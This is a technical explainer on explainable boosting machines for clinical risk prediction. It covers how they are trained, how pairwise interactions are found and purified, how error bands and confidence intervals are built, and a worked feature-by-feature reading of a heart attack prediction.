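# Explainable boosting machines for clinical risk prediction, and how maps of feature contributions support expert review

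## Risk prediction from patient tables and the case for a readable model

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions from each piece of information about a case and from some pairs of them. In medicine it usually estimates a patient's risk, such as the risk of dying from pneumonia or returning to intensive care. Because the prediction is a sum, a doctor can see how much the patient's age raised the estimate and how much a normal blood test lowered it. Software can show these amounts as bars or as a contribution heatmap, a grid of cells whose colours show the sign and size of each contribution. The hope is that an expert can tell a sound prediction from a bad one by comparing the display with the patient's record.

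*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) described the first software for explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a free package from Microsoft. The ideas behind EBMs are older and start from ordinary statistics.

### Patients as rows in a table

EBMs work on tabular data, with one row per patient and one column per feature, such as an age, a laboratory value or a diagnosis. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use a typical example, a heart disease table with 1,189 rows from five hospital systems. Eleven columns hold features such as age in years, serum cholesterol, maximum heart rate and a code from 1 to 4 for the type of chest pain. The last column holds 1 if the patient had coronary artery disease and 0 if not.

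A training program fits a risk model to rows whose outcome is known. The model then takes a new row and returns a probability to inform a decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as its worked case. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to choose the more extensive operation when that probability is 10% or above. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each patient with cancer who needs one.

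### From straight lines to curves

The traditional risk model is logistic regression, which adds up numbers to get a score. A sum can take any value, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the model adds on the log-odds scale. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below that and positive above, with no limit in either direction. A link function, written g, converts a prediction to the scale on which the model adds. For logistic regression, g(p) = ln(p/(1−p)), and a total score s converts back to a probability through p = 1/(1+e^(−s)).

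Take an invented model with two features. Every patient starts from −5, the intercept. Each year of age adds 0.05, and diabetes adds 0.8.

| Patient | Sum | Log-odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 30, no diabetes | −5 + 1.5 | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| Age 30, diabetes | −5 + 1.5 + 0.8 | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| Age 70, no diabetes | −5 + 3.5 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Age 70, diabetes | −5 + 3.5 + 0.8 | −0.7 | 33.2% |

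Diabetes adds 0.8 to the log-odds for both patients who have it, but it raises the younger patient's risk by about 3 percentage points and the older patient's by 15. In a display of log-odds contributions, two bars of equal length can therefore represent very different changes in risk.

Logistic regression draws a straight line for each feature. The year from 30 to 31 must add exactly as much as the year from 85 to 86, and a blood value that is dangerous when low and also when high, such as potassium, does not fit at all unless the analyst bends the line by hand. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani removed the restriction in the 1980s with the generalised additive model (GAM), which replaces each line with a curve:

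g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability, and β₀ is the intercept. Each fᵢ is a shape function, a curve that gives feature i's contribution at each value of the feature.

Some effects belong to two features together. A fast heart rate might be more worrying at 80 than at 25, and no separate curves for age and heart rate can express that. Later models therefore add interaction terms, each of them a table with one feature along each side:

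g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

One reason to stop at pairs is that a person can still read a two-dimensional table. Going further may also bring little gain. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a model of this form from smooth curves. In their preliminary trials, three-way terms required far too much computation and brought no significant improvement.

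An EBM is a model with this formula, whose curves and tables are learned by boosting, a procedure that adds up many small decision trees. The trees are no longer needed after training. Nori and colleagues describe each function as a lookup table that gives the contribution for a patient's value. The model adds up these contributions and converts the total into a probability.

### Reading a model and explaining one afterwards

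A glass-box model is one whose full calculation a person can inspect. Logistic regression and short lists of if-then rules are examples. A neural network with millions of parameters is a black box, because nobody can follow its arithmetic even if they can see every parameter. Researchers have developed post-hoc explanations for black boxes. A separate program computes these after training, usually by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes.

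*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed one of the most widely used ways to explain a model's predictions, the SHAP value, which is a feature's share of one prediction. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%. Knowing only a patient's age moves the prediction to 14%, knowing only their kidney function moves it to 12%, and knowing both moves it to 20%. Age adds 4 points if it is considered first and 8 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is the average, 6 points. Kidney function gets 4 points by the same reasoning. The two values add up to the 10-point difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average.

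With many features, the averaging covers every order in which they could be added. Thirty features make more than a billion combinations of known and unknown values, so software mostly estimates the average. The software can fill in the unknown values from patients in general, or only with values that fit what is already known about this patient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which clinical measurements seldom are. Different post-hoc methods diverge even further. In a study they cite, covering six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

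Lundberg and Lee wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," and they offered SHAP for models too complex to serve as their own explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questioned whether high-stakes decisions need such complex models.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, and that the user does not know which ones. If the explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten.

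A simple model fitted to explain another model can match its predictions while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may use only those.

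Doctors also know things that were never recorded in the database. A doctor who notices something alarming at the bedside needs to know whether the risk estimate already includes it, and can check this in a glass-box model. If the model is a black box with an approximate explanation, the doctor has to question both the model and the explanation.

The logical point is weaker against SHAP than against a stand-in model like ProPublica's, because exact SHAP values add up to the model's prediction for the patient. But they don't describe the rest of the function. A SHAP value of 6 points for age doesn't show what the model would have predicted for the same patient ten years younger, whereas in a GAM without interaction terms, a reader can work this out from the age curve.

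Researchers still debate this argument. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, accept post-hoc explanations in clinical work if the developers test their stability, for example by repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. They still want a readable model as a benchmark wherever its performance is comparable. The main dispute is whether readable models do perform comparably, and settling it requires a way to measure performance.

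### Measuring a risk model

The most common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but even women at extreme risk would then have predictions too low to recommend the larger operation. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the outcome. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the data contained 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

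The PR-AUC combines precision and recall. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, so its precision was 72%. Those 414 were 95% of all the women with cancer, so its recall was 95%. The PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall at every possible threshold, and for ADNEX it was 0.89. A useless model has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of patients who have the outcome, so 0.3 would be very poor for these women but might be very good for a complication that affects one patient in a hundred.

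A rare outcome is not in itself a reason to prefer PR-AUC to AUROC, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Many papers prefer it for that reason, and Zhang and colleagues still describe it as often the more informative of the two. Correcting any neighbouring pair of wrongly ranked patients improves AUROC by the same amount. PR-AUC improves more when the pair is near the top of the ranking, so it can favour groups of patients in whom the outcome is common. This emphasis on the top of the ranking may suit a ward with room for only the ten highest-risk patients, however rare the outcome is. Neither measure is enough to establish that a model is worth using, and Van Calster and colleagues state that there is no AUROC threshold above which a model is useful.

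### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be readable, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models, finding faults in the data and refitting. Her theoretical argument is that finite data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large and varied enough set of them probably contains a simple one. She presents this as a conjecture about typical datasets.

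In an early comparison on a heart disease table of 303 patients, Nori and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.916 for the EBM, against 0.890 for a random forest and 0.870 for XGBoost, two popular black-box models made of many decision trees. However, the dataset was small, every model used its default settings, and the EBM's own developers ran the comparison.

Broader evidence is mixed. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 tabular datasets and found that black-box models made of boosted decision trees are still strong contenders. Dimitriadis and colleagues' model, which has the same formula as an EBM but smooth curves, ranked seventh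 of 32 methods on 120 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The ranking does not show how far ahead the top methods were, and a difference in the third decimal place of the AUROC would hardly matter on a ward.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable models on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but the models had no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes, the usual kind in clinical risk prediction. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an EBM will beat plain logistic regression on its own patients.

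These comparisons make it plausible that readable models are slightly less accurate on average than the best black boxes, but they do not settle how the two would compare on a particular clinical dataset. Because benchmarks keep their data fixed, they also do not measure the benefit Rudin cares about most, which is that a readable model helps people find and repair faulty data. Her milder policy proposal fits this evidence well. It would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate a readable model was on the same task.

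### Readable, right and useful

The other objection, which Koike (2026) makes in *BAM*, is that the curves and pair tables of EBMs are often too jagged for a practitioner to interpret or check against medical knowledge. Koike is promoting a rival model with much simpler shapes, but the complaint seems plausible. A model with forty features and ten interaction terms has forty curves and ten tables, and Rudin herself cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once.

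It helps to ask three questions separately. Is the explanation faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached its output? Is the model right about patients? Does the explanation help the person reviewing the prediction? *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes descriptive accuracy, predictive accuracy and relevancy to a human audience.

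An EBM's explanations are faithful by construction, because the contributions on the screen are the numbers the model added up to make its prediction. A faithful explanation can still describe a mistaken model. For example, a model trained on one set of pneumonia records learned to treat asthma as protective, and an exact display of its contributions would show asthma lowering the risk. Good test scores do not rule out such errors, since a pattern can hold throughout a hospital's records and still be dangerous to use in treatment decisions. Contributions describe associations in the data, and an EBM's contributions are no better evidence of cause and effect than SHAP values.

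Testing whether the display helps reviewers requires an experiment in which clinicians judge predictions, some of them wrong, with and without the explanation, and researchers compare how many of the wrong ones they catch. Neither the formula nor the AUROC shows this, because it depends on how people respond to the display.

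## How an explainable boosting machine is trained

Each contribution a clinician sees from an EBM is an entry in a lookup table. Training starts with all the tables at zero and fills them through thousands of small corrections, each to the table for one feature. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke developed this procedure for single features in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), and Lou, Caruana and colleagues extended it to pairs of features in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013). Microsoft's InterpretML package implements both and has since changed several details.

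### Sorting values into bins

The program first divides each feature's range into bins and treats all values in a bin as equal. The bins usually hold about the same number of patients, so they are narrow where patients are common and wide where patients are rare. Patients aged 61 and 62 may get different contributions, while everyone over 90 gets the same one.

Binning makes training faster because the program does not have to re-sort the values each time it looks for a place to cut. The 2013 method used 256 bins, few enough to store each value in a single byte, and its developers found that this rarely hurt accuracy. The current default is up to 1,024 bins per feature, according to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* guide. A feature with few distinct values, such as age in whole years, uses far fewer bins. Missing values have their own bin, so a patient without a blood test still gets a contribution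 for that test.

### One pass over eight patients

This example uses eight invented surgical patients, four of whom had a complication. Age has three bins (under 50, 50–64, and 65 or over), and so does heart rate (under 80, 80–99, and 100 or over).

Half the patients had a complication, so the intercept is 0 and every patient starts with a predicted probability of 0.5. The residual is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability, so it is +0.5 for patients with a complication and −0.5 for those without one.

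The program starts with age. It fits a tree with two leaves, which makes one cut on the age scale and assigns one value to each side. It can cut at 50 or at 65. Under 50 there is one patient with a complication and one without, so their residuals cancel. The residuals of the other six cancel as well, so a cut at 50 would not reduce the error. A cut at 65 separates four patients whose residuals add up to −1 from four whose residuals add up to +1, so the program cuts there.

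For a yes-or-no outcome, the value of a leaf in log-odds is

sum of residuals ÷ sum of p(1−p)

where p is each patient's current predicted probability. For the older group this is 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25) = 1, and for the younger group it is −1. The program multiplies these values by the learning rate, a small number that limits each step. With a learning rate of 0.1, it adds 0.1 to the table entry for 65 or over and subtracts 0.1 from the two entries below.

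The program then recalculates the residuals before processing heart rate. The older patients now have a predicted probability of 0.525 and the younger ones 0.475. Six residuals have shrunk slightly, and the other two have grown because patient 2 is young and had a complication, while patient 5 is older and did not. The best cut on heart rate is at 100, where the residuals sum to −0.95 on one side and +0.95 on the other. The same formula gives leaf values of about ±0.95, which the learning rate reduces to ±0.095.

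| Patient | Age | Heart rate | Complication | Residual at start | Residual after age | Log-odds after both | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 | 68 | No | −0.5 | −0.475 | −0.195 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 45 | 74 | Yes | +0.5 | +0.525 | −0.195 | 45.1% |
| 3 | 52 | 88 | No | −0.5 | −0.475 | −0.195 | 45.1% |
| 4 | 60 | 104 | No | −0.5 | −0.475 | −0.005 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 67 | 92 | No | −0.5 | −0.525 | +0.005 | 50.1% |
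| 6 | 71 | 110 | Yes | +0.5 | +0.475 | +0.195 | 54.9% |
| 7 | 76 | 121 | Yes | +0.5 | +0.475 | +0.195 | 54.9% |
| 8 | 83 | 115 | Yes | +0.5 | +0.475 | +0.195 | 54.9% |

That completes one pass. The next one starts with age again and works on whatever residuals remain.

### Why the steps are tiny

Age and heart rate sort these patients equally well. For each feature, three of the four patients in the high group had a complication and one of the four in the low group did. But age received 0.100 and heart rate received 0.095, because the two features overlap and the age step had already reduced the residuals that both could explain.

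At a learning rate of 1, the gap is much larger. Age would receive 1.00 and heart rate 0.68, only because age came first. At InterpretML's default rate for yes-or-no outcomes, 0.015, the two steps are 0.0150 and 0.0149. Nori and colleagues explain that the rate is very low because the order of the features should not matter. Later passes would even out some of the imbalance in this example. But if the two columns were near copies of each other, the first would keep most of the credit even after later passes.

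InterpretML's overview page, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, still describes the algorithm as a strict rotation through the features, known as cyclic or round-robin boosting, but the default changed in February 2024. The package's reference page, *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, explains that the program now mixes in greedy steps, which go to whichever feature is expected to bring the largest improvement. The program takes ten greedy steps for each cyclic one, and under the current settings the cyclic steps only update the estimates of how much each feature could still help. Training begins with heavily restrained rounds (75 for yes-or-no outcomes) that set the basic shape of each curve.

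These changes can improve accuracy, but according to the reference page, they may also alter the curves. Two teams that train EBMs on the same patients with different package versions could therefore show their clinicians different curves. A team that wants the older behaviour can switch off the greedy steps.

### Why the trees are so small

A tree with two leaves describes only crudely how risk depends on age. Adding thousands of trees produces a more detailed curve, because they can split at different ages.

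GAMs built from larger trees were less accurate. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke compared ways of fitting GAMs on five real datasets with numerical outcomes and six with yes-or-no outcomes. The baseline was a GAM built from splines, which are smooth curves made by joining polynomials. For yes-or-no outcomes, trees with three leaves made 6% fewer errors than splines on average, and trees with 16 leaves made 3% fewer. For numerical outcomes, trees with two leaves reduced the error by 4%, while trees with 16 leaves increased it by 9%. The larger trees fitted chance patterns in the training data. Random forests, which can also use interactions, did better than all the GAMs and made 20% fewer errors than splines on the yes-or-no datasets.

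Splines had the opposite problem of smoothing away real structure. Lou and colleagues point out that many things change abruptly, including human decisions. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a threshold, and a patient's risk may then jump at that value. A tree can reproduce the jump, whereas a spline spreads it over the neighbouring values. However, trees also produce more jagged curves, and a reader cannot always tell a real jump from noise.

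### Stopping and averaging

If training continued for long enough, the curves would fit the noise. In the example above, later passes would eventually split age at 50 and raise the predicted risk for all patients under 50, because one of the two in the training data, a 45-year-old, had a complication.

Early stopping guards against overfitting. Before training, the program sets aside a random 15% of the patients as a validation set. It measures the error on these patients during training and stops after 100 rounds without improvement. Training rarely reaches the upper limit of 50,000 rounds.

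The result still depends on which patients are in the validation set, so InterpretML repeats the procedure 14 times with different random splits and averages the 14 models. Averaging cancels much of the noise specific to each split. The reference page suggests that a little overfitting in each model can therefore improve the average. In 2019 the developers recommended 100 repetitions for the best accuracy, but the current guide reports no observable benefit beyond 14.

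### From trees to tables

Because each tree uses only one feature, the program can calculate the tree's value for every bin of that feature, then add up the values from all the trees that use it. For example, if one tree gives −0.10 below age 65 and +0.10 above it, and another gives +0.02 below age 50 and −0.01 above it, the total is −0.08 below 50, −0.11 between 50 and 65, and +0.09 above 65.

| Age | First tree | Second tree | Table entry |
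| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 50–64 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| 65 or over | +0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

Ten thousand trees can be combined into a table in the same way, and the table gives exactly the same predictions as the trees. The program then averages the tables of the 14 models entry by entry.

Different combinations of tables and intercept can give the same predictions. For example, adding 0.2 to every entry of the age table and subtracting 0.2 from the intercept would leave all predictions unchanged. The usual convention is to centre each table so that its average over the training patients is zero. If a table has 0 for patients under 65 and 0.5 for the rest, and 60% of the training patients are under 65, its average is 0.2. Centring changes the entries to −0.2 and +0.3 and raises the intercept by 0.2.

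Because contributions are centred, a clinician should read a contribution of zero as the average contribution of that feature among the training patients, not as a sign that the feature is irrelevant or the value is healthy. In a model trained on intensive care patients, a blood pressure that would alarm a family doctor may have a contribution of zero.

Because the finished model is a set of tables, people can also edit it. InterpretML can remove a term, scale it down or force a curve to move in only one direction, for example so that risk never falls as a tumour marker rises. Its developers recommend imposing a one-direction rule after training. If the rule is imposed during training, the model may compensate through a correlated feature, and the curve no longer shows that the data broke the rule.

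### Finding the pairs that matter

Suppose that diabetes and kidney disease together add 1 to a numerical risk score, that neither adds anything alone, and that each of the four combinations is equally common. The best-fitting model with a separate term for each condition predicts −0.25 for patients with neither condition, 0.25 for patients with one and 0.75 for patients with both. The residuals are +0.25 for patients with neither condition or both, and −0.25 for patients with exactly one. No change to either term can reduce the residuals overall.

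An EBM has to find patterns like this among all possible pairs, and 30 features already make 435 of them. Fitting a full table for each would be slow. Lou, Caruana and colleagues therefore devised a quick test called FAST, which the program runs on the residuals once the single-feature terms are finished. For each pair, it works as follows:

1. Cut each feature once, which divides the patients into four groups.
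2. Predict the mean residual in each group.
3. Calculate how much this reduces the squared error.
4. Repeat for every combination of cuts and keep the largest reduction as the strength of the pair.

A group of n patients whose residuals add up to S reduces the squared error by S²/n. In the diabetes example, each group has 100 patients and S is 25 or −25, so each of the four groups contributes 6.25. The total reduction is 25, which is all of the squared error. The program keeps running totals for each pair of features, so it does not go through the patients again for every new cut. With eight bins per feature, there are only 49 combinations of cuts to try.

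In a test on 10,000 artificial cases with ten features, FAST ranked ten of the eleven pairs that truly interact at the top, but it placed a false pair above the eleventh, which had a weak effect. Two other methods found all eleven but took thousands of times longer, and the slower one took almost a week.

FAST needs a lot of data to rank pairs well. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and in Lou and colleagues' simulations the ranking became reasonably accurate only with about a million cases and was poor when there were fewer cases than pairs. Many clinical datasets have a few thousand patients and dozens of features, so the pairs in a clinical EBM are somewhat suspect, especially the weaker ones.

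Correlated features cause another error. If creatinine interacts with age, then urea, which tends to rise with creatinine, may seem to interact with age too. Lou and colleagues deliberately created such a case, with a correlation of 0.95, and FAST shortlisted the false pair. The false pair lost most of its weight in the next stage of training, where it competed with the true one. This works only if the true pair is also on the shortlist.

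### Fitting the pairs

The program then freezes the single-feature curves and fits the shortlisted pairs to the residuals. An ordinary decision tree does this poorly because it chooses its first cut by looking at one feature. In the diabetes example, the mean residual is zero both for patients with diabetes and for those without, so the first cut would be arbitrary. The 2013 method instead chooses three cuts together, one on the first feature and a separate cut on the second feature on each side of that cut. Boosting then sums many of these small trees into a table.

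The 2013 paper tested pairs on ten datasets, none of them clinical, and found that they made a large difference on some. In recognising printed letters, adding pairs cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6%, while a random forest had an error rate of 6.2%. On a particle physics dataset, the rate fell only from 28.8% to 28.2%. Averaged over the five yes-or-no tasks, adding pairs to a plain GAM removed about a fifth of its error, leaving it almost as accurate as a random forest.

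Users can set the number of pairs, and the default has grown. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret* show that InterpretML included no pairs by default until January 2021 and then ten. The current default is three times the number of features for yes-or-no outcomes and five times for numerical ones. A model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from 40 features therefore has 120 pair tables by default, far more than a clinical panel will read. The guide recommends choosing the number with readability in mind, and suggests starting with too many pairs and dropping the least important. Researchers can also rank the pairs before training a model, using the function described in InterpretML's *measure_interactions*.

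The GAMI-Tree paper, which proposes a rival model with the same formula, criticises this part of the EBM. FAST's four flat groups only roughly approximate an interaction. If the effect of potassium on risk depends on kidney function at both very low and very high potassium, a single cut can capture only one end of the pattern, and the pair may rank too low. GAMI-Tree fits sloping lines within the leaves of its trees, where an EBM fits constants, and uses a different filter for pairs, which the paper reports is more accurate than FAST. The criticism seems fair for smooth effects but weaker for sharp thresholds, which constants describe well. FAST also only has to produce a shortlist, and the tables then fitted to the chosen pairs are much finer. Since a revision in February 2024, InterpretML's version of the test also takes account of the curvature of the error, which for a yes-or-no outcome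 is the p(1−p) in the leaf formula. That should improve the selection, but the test is still limited to one cut per feature.

### Two explanations of the same model

A pair table can contain effects that depend on only one of its two features. Fitting the single-feature curves first keeps most of these effects out of the tables, but early stopping can leave some of them out of the curves, and the pair trees then fit them. Different sets of curves and tables can therefore produce the same predictions.

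Purification produces one version by moving every single-feature effect out of the pair table and into the matching curve. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) gives a simple algorithm for this. For each row of the table, the algorithm subtracts the row's mean from every cell and adds that mean to the curve for the row's feature. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero.

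Suppose the table for diabetes and kidney disease holds 0, 0, 0 and 1, with the 1 for patients who have both, and that all four cells have equal weight. Start with the rows:

| | No kidney disease | Kidney disease | Row mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No diabetes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The row means are 0 and 0.5. Moving them from the table to the diabetes curve leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and −0.5 and +0.5 in the second. The column means are now −0.25 and +0.25, and moving them to the kidney disease curve leaves +0.25 on one diagonal of the table and −0.25 on the other. Finally, centring the diabetes curve moves its mean of 0.25 to the intercept and changes its values from 0 and 0.5 to −0.25 and +0.25.

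| Patient | Intercept | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Pair | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Diabetes only | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Kidney disease only | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

The totals are the same as in the original table, so no prediction has changed, but the explanation has changed for every patient. Before purification, every term contributed zero for a patient with diabetes alone. Now the display shows diabetes raising that patient's risk by 0.25 and two other terms together cancelling the increase.

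Both versions represent the model faithfully. The purified version is unique once the weights are fixed, and its curves show the average effect of each feature, but it can be harder to read. For example, the original table shows directly that two conditions are dangerous together, while the purified version needs three terms to show this.

The weights also matter. Suppose each condition affects 10% of patients, independently of the other, and each cell is weighted by its share of the patients. A patient with both conditions then gets 0.01 from the intercept, 0.09 from each condition and 0.81 from the pair. The total is still 1, but most of it now comes from the pair. A clinician who sees a large bar for an interaction should know whether the developers purified the model and with what weights. InterpretML has a purification function, which has also handled tables of three or more features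 since June 2024.

### Error bands and what they leave out

The 14 models from the repeated training also give a measure of uncertainty. For each bin, InterpretML stores the standard deviation of the 14 values and draws it as an error band around the curve. The band is usually wide where there are few patients. If the curve for age rises sharply at 95 inside a wide band, a reader has good reason to ignore the rise.

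These bands tend to be too narrow. Each of the 14 training sets is a random 85% of the same patients, so the sets overlap heavily and the models resemble each other more than models from 14 different hospitals would. For a simple average, such as the mean potassium of a group, the spread between random 85% selections is only about 0.42 times the true standard error. The factor for a boosted curve will be different, but the overlap narrows its band too.

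An alternative is the bootstrap, which draws a sample of patients the same size as the original data but allows repeats. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke retrained their models on bootstrap samples to get confidence intervals for their curves. This avoids the fixed 85% overlap, but it requires training the full model many times, and there was no proof that the intervals were correct for boosted trees.

Neither kind of resampling can detect a mistake that is present throughout the data, such as the apparent protective effect of asthma in the pneumonia records. The mistake recurs in every resample, so the band around it may be very narrow. Drawing bands one curve at a time also hides trade-offs between curves. When two features are correlated, the model may assign an effect mostly to the first feature in one resample and mostly to the second in another. Both bands then look wide, although the sum of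 the two contributions hardly varies.

### Intervals with a proof behind them

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive confidence intervals without retraining the model many times. To do so they had to change the boosting. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree t to the curve f, scaled by the learning rate λ:

new f = f + λt

Their version keeps a running average. At round b, the update is

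new f = ((b−1)/b) f + (λ/b) t

By the end, every tree has the same small weight, and the curves converge to a limit as training continues. With an ordinary sum of trees, the curves keep fitting noise until training stops.

Averaging also shrinks the curves. Each tree fits the residual y − f, and in the limit f must equal λ times the average tree. So f = λ(y − f), which gives f = λy/(1+λ). With λ = 1, the curves have half their proper height, and the program has to double them. A second version doesn't need this correction because, when it fits a new tree for a feature, it subtracts the contributions of the other features but not those of that feature's own earlier trees.

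At the limit, each point on a curve is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The random errors in a weighted sum of many outcomes approximately follow a normal distribution, so a 95% confidence interval for the second version is

f(x) ± 1.96 × σ × ‖r(x)‖

where σ is the estimated size of the noise in the outcomes, r(x) lists the weight of each training outcome, and ‖r(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The program can calculate this from the bins, so the time for each interval does not grow with the number of patients.

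The proof assumes that the true outcome is a sum of single-feature curves plus independent noise of constant size. The curves cannot jump, which rules out the sharp treatment thresholds that were a reason for using trees. The density of the data must stay above some minimum in every region. The trees' split points must not depend on the outcomes used to set the leaf values, although Fang and colleagues report that the method works well in practice when they do. The first version also needs either features that hardly overlap or a very low learning rate. The second tolerates some overlap, but less as the number of features grows.

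Fang and colleagues tested the second version on 1,000 artificial cases for which they knew the true curves. They compared it with an EBM retrained on 250 bootstrap samples. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Features | Method | Typical error | Coverage | Interval width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Bootstrap EBM | 0.51 | 29% | 0.39 |
| 5 | New method | 0.66 | 95% | 2.61 |
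| 20 | Bootstrap EBM | 0.58 | 51% | 0.80 |
| 20 | New method | 1.00 | 95% | 3.90 |

The bootstrap intervals were much too narrow. With five features, they extended about 0.2 on either side of the prediction, while the typical error was 0.5. Some of that gap may come from noise in individual outcomes, which a band around a curve is not meant to cover. The new intervals had the right coverage, but they were five to seven times as wide, and the new model's predictions were less accurate than the ordinary EBM's. On real data, the loss of accuracy was often small. In a dataset of 1,700 heart attack patients and 111 features, the two models had the same error, and the new one trained in 3.5 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for the EBM.

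Fang and colleagues leave three cases to future work: yes-or-no outcomes, noise that varies in size, and pairs that share a feature. Clinical EBMs usually predict a yes-or-no outcome and often include pairs that share a feature, so for now their error bands have to come from resampling.

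## A heart attack prediction read feature by feature and drawn as a heatmap

Once training has filled the tables, explaining a prediction takes only a few lookups and some addition. *Interpretable Prediction of Myocardial Infarction Using Explainable Boosting Machines* (Kucukakcali, Balikci Cicek and Akbulut, 2025) describes an EBM trained to recognise heart attacks (myocardial infarctions) in records from a heart centre in Erbil, Iraq. The paper gives the main feature contributions to the prediction for Patient 4, a 60-year-old who did have a heart attack.

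The model uses age, sex, heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, blood glucose, and two substances that leak from damaged heart muscle, troponin and CK-MB. It has no interaction terms, so the intercept and one contribution from each of the eight features fully determine the prediction.

### Adding up Patient 4

| Part of the score | Patient's value | Contribution | Running total | As a probability |
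| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | | about +3.5 | 3.5 | 97.1% |
| CK-MB | 21.51 | about +5 | 8.5 | 99.98% |
| Troponin | 0.01 | about −4 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| Six other features | | "limited" | 5.8 | 99.7% |

The three published numbers add up to log-odds of 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of 98.9%. The paper reports 99.7%, which corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.997/0.003) = 5.8. The other six features and rounding must account for the difference of 1.3.

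If the published numbers were exact, the six features would contribute about +0.22 each on average, and bars that short would be hard to see beside a bar of +5. Rounding could also explain most of the gap. If the paper rounded the two contributions to whole numbers and the intercept to the nearest half, the true sum could be up to 1.25 higher or lower. The published figures are therefore compatible with the prediction, but a reader cannot confirm it from them. The gap raises the predicted risk only from 98.9% to 99.7%, but this multiplies the odds by 3.7 and cuts the estimated chance of no heart attack from 1.1% to 0.3%.

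A complete display includes the intercept and every contribution, which together account for the whole prediction. For example, InterpretML's *EBM Internals* describes a toy model with a numerical outcome, in which an intercept of 450 and contributions of 84.55 and 15.45 add up to exactly the predicted 550.

Because the model adds up feature contributions, a reader can also check one patient's prediction against another's. In a model without interaction terms, two patients with the same troponin must get the same troponin contribution. Patient 1, who had no heart attack, also had a troponin of 0.01, but a CK-MB of only 1.42. The model gave this patient a 99.2% probability of no heart attack, which is a score of −4.8. Subtracting the intercept and the shared troponin contribution of −4 leaves about −4.3 for CK-MB and the six minor features. Most of the difference between the two predictions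 therefore comes from CK-MB.

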